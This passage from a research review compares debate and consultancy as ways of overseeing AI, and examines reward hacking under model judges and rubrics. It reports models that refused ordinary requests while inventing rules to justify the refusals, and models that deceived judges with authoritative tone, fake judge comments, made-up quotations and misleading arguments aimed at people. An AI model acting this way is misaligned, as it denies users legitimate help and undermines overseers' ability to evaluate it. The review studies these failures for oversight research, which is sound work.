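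The judges also reported probabilities. Each round of human debate raised the log-probability they gave the right answer by 0.09 bits on average, compared with only 0.01 bits for human consultancy. Judges who heard a human consultant were right about three times in four, but they were often confident when wrong, and those errors offset nearly all of the gain.

Michael and colleagues then looked at why judges made mistakes. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater did not use evidence that was in the story. More skilled advisers should make the first problem more common and the second less common, and a larger experiment soon tested this.

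### Making the advisers more persuasive

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of hidden story, with language models as the advisers. The models are now several generations old, but the experiment is still the clearest test because it varied persuasiveness directly. The adviser wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one it predicted the judge would prefer. C2 searches through rubrics in a similar way, but Khan and colleagues never used the gold label to choose an argument. They measured an adviser's persuasiveness by how often the judge sided with it, whether it had been assigned the right answer or the wrong one.

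With 16 versions per argument, the judges' accuracy was:

| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The judge was generally more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. In a tournament among 20 debaters, being assigned the right answer also helped stronger debaters more than weaker ones. The extra search helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

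Some of the decline in consultancy is simple arithmetic. Let w₁ be the share of judges who side with an honest consultant and w₀ the share who side with a dishonest one. If the two are equally common, then

persuasiveness = ½ (w₁ + w₀)

accuracy = ½ (w₁ + 1 − w₀)

If half the consultants are honest and consultants always win, the judge's accuracy is 50%. If they win 90% of the time, accuracy can be at most 60%, which happens when all the honest consultants and 80% of the dishonest ones win. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that the judge in Khan's experiment agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Debate has no such limit, because the judge has to side with one of the two debaters, and equally good debaters each win half the time on average.

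A simple model shows why it matters whether an adviser has an opponent. Suppose the judge starts undecided, and an adviser's skill moves the judge's log-odds by s toward the answer it defends, plus another 1 if that answer is right. An honest consultant then moves the judge s + 1 toward the right answer, and a dishonest one moves the judge s toward the wrong answer. In a debate between equally skilled advisers, their skill cancels, leaving a shift of 1 toward the right answer.

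| Skill (s) | Judge believes honest consultant | Judge believes dishonest consultant | Accuracy, consultancy | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 57% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 51% | 73% |

A developer who saw only the honest consultants would see accuracy rise from 73% to 98% even as the consultants became nearly useless. In this model, skill makes no difference to debate, so the improvement that Khan and colleagues found in debate means that the advantage of being right also grew. One likely reason is that their stronger debaters quoted more of the story and invented fewer quotes.

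Inventing quotes was risky for the advisers because software marked each quote as verified if it matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotes. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell in both protocols when judges saw only the arguments, and rose when they saw only the quotes, compared with seeing both. Parrish and colleagues' judges also did best with passages and no arguments. In both experiments, the judges benefited from evidence they could trust, and the advisers' arguments added little or did harm.

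### Is it the rebuttals?

There are three main accounts of why debate helps. The original one, from Irving, Christiano and Amodei, is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so an opponent will expose false claims. A simpler account is that the judge sees the best evidence for both answers. The third is that training rewards an adviser less for a trick that exploits the judge's weaknesses when an opponent can use the same trick or offer something better.

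Arnesen and colleagues separated these by inventing protocols between consultancy and debate. They trained one copy of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to win debates about hidden stories, and another to persuade as a consultant. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned to be less agreeable and better calibrated. Its accuracy on 433 questions, averaged over the stages of training, was:

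| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side in a separate session, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Hearing each side separately added 4 points, and reading them side by side added 3 more. Only the last 2 points could come from rebuttal, and even these may have another cause, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. The judge was as accurate with single-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, as with two-turn debates. The debaters wrote what looked like rebuttals, but these apparently helped the judge little.

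The evidence fits the third account better. During training, the debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story. The consultants came to quote 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant, and in their second turn they mostly repeated the quotes from their first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested the same advisers with a judge that had not been used in training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. What the debaters learned worked on judges in general, while much of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge they trained against. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, and consultancy training had no clear effect on it. The experiment with four cells of an image also supports the third account.

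These results don't rule out that refutation helps judges, because a model with 8 billion parameters may be bad at refuting. In the human debates, a quarter of the judges' mistakes came when they stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Judges were also more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants, even though the debaters quoted less per round. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when a capable opponent could have refuted it and didn't. If so, the prospect of rebuttal can keep advisers honest even when rebuttals rarely change a verdict. A test that deletes the replies from finished debates would miss this effect.

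### When the judge can see the whole problem

When the judge can't see the story, an opponent can help by quoting what the other side left out. Most of the training systems described earlier hide only the label from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to tasks of this kind, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe the gains it found for debate over consultancy as smaller, and set out to learn when debate helps.

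*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, rewritten June 2026) reports the gains in accuracy. The judge reads a programming problem or an abstract puzzle together with a solution from a stronger model. In consultancy, the stronger model defends its own solution. In debate, a second copy of that model acts as a critic and decides for itself whether to agree. Elasky and colleagues then checked whether judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves or merely summarized what they had read.

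| Stronger model and judge | Task | Accuracy gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 10.8 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 10.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.6 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.3 | 82% | 31% |
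| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.6 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two. With only five pairings, and none where just one condition held, the experiment can't show that both are necessary.

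The later post makes the second condition look weaker. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The same judge had done its own checking in 98% of the correct verdicts reviewed. Critics presumably make their mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. If they are right, their debates work somewhat like OpenTrust, the imaginary protocol in which the judge believes whatever a mostly truthful adviser tells it.

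The post also adds mathematics problems, and in one pairing an unopposed adviser lowered the judge's score. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The smaller gpt-oss model scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, 0.682 when the stronger model also defended that solution, and 0.746 when a critic joined the exchange. Debate beat consultancy here, but the judge did about as well with no argument at all.

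Rebuttals again made little difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant with no critic did not close the gap with debate, so the benefit doesn't come simply from the judge reading more text.

A commenter on the post objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the setup is closer to a grader with extra steps. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates are not adversarial. They chose the format because consultancy looks artificially bad when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't have given. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results then show the value of a competent second opinion and give little evidence about what happens when two advisers try equally hard to win. *Investigating the limits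 of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the broader question of where unstructured debate stops working.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction stories had no prior opinion about the answers, but people judging claims about COVID-19 often do. Rahman and colleagues recruited equal numbers of judges with mainstream and skeptical views. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% and raised the skeptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Much of debate's advantage came from judges keeping answers that were already right. In the mainstream group, judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

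The newest study found a similar pattern for people but not for models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects. They paired each right and wrong answer with a broader belief that made it seem plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to get detailed questions about them wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The 16-point gain slightly overstates debate's advantage, because the people in the debates happened to start below chance. Their final accuracy was about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's.

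Debate helped some language model judges and may have hurt others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss the debates in panels. When the members of a panel were all alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even though the minorities with the right answer had been more confident. In diverse panels, the effect reversed. This is a concern for the methods in this report, which usually rely on a single model as judge, because a blind spot in that model would help only one of the debaters.

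An adviser's own opinions also seem to affect how persuasive it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate 145 moral and other contentious questions that have no recorded answer. It first established which side each model favored, then had the model argue both. Every model was more persuasive when it defended its own view. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which were which, it rated those *against* the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. A developer therefore can't assume that the arguments rated higher for quality are the ones that win.

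Carro and colleagues read the first result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually picked the same side of a question no matter which model defended it, with average agreement between 78% and 86% depending on the protocol. Language models learn from similar text and may well share opinions, so a model arguing for its own view may often be arguing for the judge's. Without right answers to compare against, the experiment can't separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of agreeing with the judge.

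### What an opponent cancels

When an unopposed adviser persuades a judge, the result depends on the strength of the adviser's case, its skill at persuasion, and the judge's readiness to agree. The honest and dishonest consultants in the COVID-19 sessions show how large the effect of the last two can be. An equally skilled opponent cancels out whatever works for both answers, so a win in debate is better evidence that the winning side's case had some merit. Developers can also collect this evidence without labels. Khan and colleagues ranked their debaters by wins alone and found that the ranking predicted the judge's accuracy.

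The cancellation depends on how evenly the two sides are matched. In the 2025 debates where the models spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more often than chance in nearly every pairing, an advantage unrelated to which side was right. A judge's prior beliefs or blind spots also don't cancel if they favor the wrong answer. In the simple model above, being right would then put an adviser at a disadvantage, and debate would lead the judge to the wrong answer more often than not.

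C2's helpful and misleading rubrics for each item resemble the two sides of a debate, but C2 doesn't compare how strongly they influenced the judge. In the example of 16 random rubrics, the two would be equally influential on average, and a judge who read both together would have no reason to change the verdict.

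## What do models learn when they are rewarded for moving a judge?

A model rewarded according to a judge's verdicts can raise its reward by giving better answers or by getting better at persuading the judge. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much of each a model learns. They trained on mathematics problems with known answers but used those answers only to check the results, so the reward came entirely from the judge.

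### A solver alone with its judge

The *solver*, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem and the written solution. The solver's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that accept the final answer. The judge gets about two-thirds of the problems right when it solves them itself. The solver starts slightly below that but soon overtakes it, so the judge is then grading solutions that it often couldn't have produced.

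To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

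When most solutions are right, a judge can have high accuracy even if it accepts most of the wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.40. If it later accepts all 75 right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, its accuracy only drops to 76%, but its MCC drops to 0.17.

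When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver had learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed and to add comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it tended to repeat the solver's steps instead of checking them.

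In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a pile one at a time, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. The solver assumed the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may receive it after typing several others, so the right answer is 704. The judge repeated the assumption with approval and accepted 128.

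Early in training, being right can be the easiest way to win over the judge. Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training on the judge's verdicts brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak before the solver turned to hacking the judge.

The tricks carried over to new problems more easily than the mathematics did. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the solver for true answers instead, it received much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when the reward came from the judge. They attribute this to the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few items that reward persuasion could teach the model a habit it uses everywhere.

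In a preliminary test, the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, much as C2's judge picks between responses. The solver hacked this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

### Adding a critic

In the debate version, the same model also plays a *critic*, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. The critic's reward is the share of the votes the solver loses.

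| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's reward and training on true answers. That gain is only two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. This stability is probably worth more than the gain, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

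The evidence for the higher peak comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but they note that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate and used only about half of each batch to train the solver's solutions. Some of the delay in hacking could therefore come from slower learning, though that wouldn't obviously raise the peak.

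The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer, the judge favored the long ones, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the work that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They fixed this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a word limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. They now think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

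Within the limits, the critic found real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. Early in training it often agreed that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver was allowed to reply, accuracy recovered almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a critic. The solver argued poorly too, using capital letters and making accusations against the critic.

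Kenton and colleagues can tolerate this because they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic's text after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts, and they accept that it may lie. C2 can't accept a helper that may lie, because its judge will rely on the helper's rubrics.

### Knowing the answer and conveying it

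The critic in these debates earns reward only by arguing that a solution is wrong. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for serving the truth, which is the closest test so far of the verdict-shift rule. They froze the solver, trained only the critic, and used the true answers to calculate its reward in one of two ways:

- In *B-judge*, the critic assesses the solution itself and earns reward if its assessment is correct.
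- In *B-convince*, the critic writes to the frozen judge and earns reward if the judge reaches the correct verdict, whether that means accepting the solution or rejecting it.

B-convince is essentially the verdict-shift rule, although, like Rubric-ARM's reward, it leaves out the judge's verdict without help.

The B-judge critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems, while the B-convince critic improved only slowly. The model could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, but rewarding it through the judge was a poor way to get it to do so. The two rewards are on different scales, so the learning curves don't show exactly how much slower B-convince was.

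Kenton and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which they have not tested. The judge may be too noisy, so that a good critique is sometimes followed by a wrong verdict and gets no reward. Or it may be too stubborn to change its first assessment, so that good and bad critiques get the same reward and the critic has nothing to learn from.

Noise can't be the only cause, since the lone solver quickly learned to hack the same judge from its votes. But noise should matter more in B-convince. A trick that makes the judge more favorable raises the solver's reward on every problem, so the solver can learn it even from a noisy reward. The same trick helps the B-convince critic when the solution is right and hurts it when the solution is wrong. Most of what the critic can still learn is specific to each problem, and noise can obscure it more easily.

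Stubbornness as an explanation has a similar problem. This judge changed its verdict in response to long critiques on almost every problem, so it can be moved. It would have to resist sound arguments in particular, which is possible if it can't follow the mathematics well enough to recognize them.

Another, simpler reason for the delay may be that the B-convince critic has to learn from one indirect reward both which solutions are right and how to say so. Starting B-convince from a critic that had already finished B-judge would show how much of the delay comes from each task. Taking more votes per critique would test the noise explanation, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't help if critiques can't change the judge's verdict.

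ReVeR's second stage used the same kind of reward for rubrics, and discrimination rose by only one point. That fits the B-convince result, although ReVeR's helper had already learned by imitation and had less room to improve.

### Why other experiments with critics disagree

A similar experiment from 2026 was less reassuring. Its solver and critic were both the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker of its two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, accuracy on new problems rose more with a critic than without one, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate. In the longer debates, their agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it agreed with the solver at first, then attacked the solution in the last turn, when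 the solver could no longer reply.

The solver kept improving under a judge this bad because the training compared several attempts at the same problem. If a critic lowers all their scores by about the same amount, the better attempt still gets a higher reward.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results mainly to the problems used. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they suspect this is why the other experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Length limits may matter as much, because a critique of up to 768 tokens can be several times the maximum Kenton and colleagues allowed, and their own critic also dominated the game when it could write at length. The Qwen results come from a single random seed, and the experimenters had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the solver alone.

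Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked in 2026 whether the critic needs to be optimized. Instead of training, it used *best-of-N* selection, which takes less compute. In this method, a model writes many outputs and keeps the one that scores best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker judge gave the probability that the solution was right. From these probabilities, the researchers could calculate what would happen if the critic chose whichever of ten critiques lowered the judge's probability most, and the solver chose the solution with the highest probability after that critique.

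Without a critic, stronger selection on programming problems raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reduced this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming, formal proofs or visual puzzles. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving the solver more room to think worked better than debate.

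In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a solver with a frozen critic did no better than the solver alone, which seems to contradict this result. They concluded that the critic has to train along with the solver. But the two methods apply different kinds of pressure. Best-of-N can only select from outputs a model already produces, one question at a time. With reinforcement learning, a model can learn a trick on one problem and use it on all the others, and a critic that never changes gives it a fixed target. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such general tricks.

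Its critics also could not reason privately. They often listed and retracted several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. The main experiment had 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from optimizing the critic.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a more elaborate protocol called *prover-estimator debate*, which is meant to stop a debater from hiding a mistake inside a claim that is too hard to refute. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough to check. In theory, only an honest prover should do well.

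Guan and Hou report that training led to strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information, but their measurements show that the models hardly learned. The prover barely changed from its original version during training, so it can't have learned much of an exploit. Its average reward remained negative or near zero, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%.

The paper attributes the poor results to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can find, and argues that this is not just a matter of scale. But its main model had only 1 billion parameters, and its largest, with 8 billion, trained for 120 iterations. The prover had to break down claims from long stories, and even the 3-billion-parameter version often produced claims unrelated to the one it was meant to support. The experiment shows that this protocol is hard to get working with small models,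 but gives little evidence about what a capable prover would learn from it.

### Fooling a stronger judge

Kenton and colleagues could detect hacking because mathematics problems have answers. For essays or advice, they suggest using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues had already tried this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), and the stronger judge was fooled too.

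gpt-oss-120B, the model that supplied the rewards for TAIScore, scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller judges were trained to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from gpt-oss-120B's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Other models were then trained on the smaller judges' scores, and gpt-oss-120B graded the results.

As usual, the training scores of models trained on the judges that scored immediately approached the maximum, while the scores gpt-oss-120B gave them eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120B made the small judge agree with it more often, but didn't prevent it either.

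The reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. The scores that gpt-oss-120B gave rose along with theirs, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly much faster, but the most successful model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests, made up a rule to justify each refusal and praised its own response. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its outputs and found this pattern consistently. When they rewrote gpt-oss-120B's instructions to warn against it, gpt-oss-120B still gave high scores.

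The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the trained model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another version trained with a judge that compared responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests.

The small judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120B's reasoning, so they probably share some of its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the models trained against those judges got undeserved high scores from them but not from gpt-oss-120B. Shared training does not so easily explain the high scores from GPT-4.1, which was not involved in the training. High scores from a stronger judge, or even an unrelated one, are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful.

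### From model judges to people

Persuasion learned from an automatic judge can also work on people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The reward for story answers came from a model of human preferences, trained in one version on general chatbot comparisons and in another on people's judgments of similar arguments. Programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how people checked code in a pilot study.

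Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they approved of the models' outputs and how often they accepted wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
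| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Wrong answers about stories came with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence, and wrong programs became harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, accuracy rose and the models misled people much less often.

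In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the story experiments. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input didn't include the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning the right answers, and its reward depended little on whether it gave them.

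Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. They did not repeat the study with people or retrain the programming models, whose code cut off about a third of the problems.

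So the original story results show what a model learns when neither it nor its judge has the evidence, and they probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary training. That condition is still relevant to the verdict-shift rule, because a small judge may see the whole item but lack the knowledge to check a helper's claims.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a judge and its advisers together. One model at OpenAI, the *prover*, solved school math problems in two roles. In its *helpful* role it had to write correct solutions that convinced a much smaller judge, and in its *sneaky* role it had to write wrong solutions that did the same. If V′ is the judge's score for a solution minus the average for that batch, the reward was:

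- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

After each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new judge on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from all the earlier provers. Each new judge therefore learned to reject the wrong solutions that had fooled its predecessors. Judges became harder to fool over the rounds, but the method depended on the judge's size. A judge with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

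People then had 45 seconds to check each solution. Over the rounds, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, though the sneaky results come from a pilot study with design flaws. Learning to convince a small model had made correct solutions clearer to people and wrong ones harder to catch, and the check on correctness in the reward determined which kind each prover learned to write.

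C2's misleading rubrics play a similar role to the sneaky prover's solutions, but they are the worst rubrics from an ordinary helper, not the work of one trained to mislead. C2's judge therefore gets much less practice against skilled deception.

The helpful prover was also less accurate than one trained for correct answers alone, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. But rewarding correctness alone made the solutions so strange that people had trouble checking them. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this trade-off by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to rewrite the solver's solutions so they are easier to check. Accuracy did not fall, and the solutions appeared easier to follow, but the paper leaves a proper test with people to future work.

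## Do criteria chosen by their effect on a judge hold up when a model is trained on them?

A rubric that leads a judge to the right verdicts on stored answers is often reused as the reward for training a model. The writers of the stored answers weren't trying to satisfy the rubric, but the model's answers change in response to it during training.

The usual test for the first use is *ranking accuracy*, the share of stored pairs in which the reward r scores the preferred answer above the other:

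r(x, y_preferred) > r(x, y_other)

For the second use, the important quantity is the average true quality r* of the trained model's answers. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this, because those answers don't exist when the developer tests the rubric.

In an invented example, a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach Earth. The criterion is "Does the response support its answer with specific figures?", and the judge gives one point per figure.

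| Answer | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, preferred | 8 minutes 20 seconds, because the Sun is 150 million km away and light covers 300,000 km a second | 3 |
| Stored, rejected | Light is so fast that it arrives at once | 0 |
| Written after training | 8 minutes 20 seconds, then light's travel times to a dozen planets and moons, five of them wrong | 13 |

Suppose a criterion that rewards citing figures favors the preferred answer in 80 of 100 stored pairs, because people who know a subject tend to cite more figures. The verdict-shift rule would label the criterion helpful on most of those pairs. But once a model is trained on the criterion, it can earn points by adding figures without knowing the subject, so figures are no longer a reliable sign of knowledge.

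The rule can also discard criteria needed for training. ReVeR's helper lost requirements such as "written entirely in Spanish" because both stored responses usually met them. If the remaining rubric is used as a reward, nothing in it discourages a model from drifting into English. Criteria against rare faults have the same problem, since they seldom change a verdict on stored responses.

### More complete answers with more mistakes

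In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this second stage at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics, rather than from a verdict-shift tag, so the study is only indirect evidence about the rule.

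The training was run once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120B. Three frontier models then marked the same answers with the same rubrics. In the medical run with the weak judge, all three frontier models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

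A better judge did not solve the problem. The three frontier models also compared the original medical model with the one trained under gpt-oss-120B. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7, were:

| | Before training | After training |
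|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, carried 90.2% of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of absence-based criteria, down from 51.6%. The share met rose most for criteria about disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. It rose only from 36.2% to 39.1% for criteria that required checking for correctness, and fell from 59.4% to 53.0% for those that ruled out particular content.

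This imbalance is hard to avoid because someone writing criteria can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong. Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The extra mistakes seem to come mostly from making more claims.

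Mahmoud and colleagues call this analysis correlational. They did not test the explanation by rebalancing the rubrics and training again, and they trained each version only once. Their prompt may also have made the judges without rubrics harsher on long answers, because it told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer.

The untrained model earned 75% of the available reward from the frontier models when it could see the medical rubric while answering, and 25% when it could not. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. The model could therefore already do most of what the criteria required if it knew what they were. Training on hidden rubrics probably taught it to guess their contents, and including more points in an answer is an easy way to do that.

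### What an answer earns for naming one more thing

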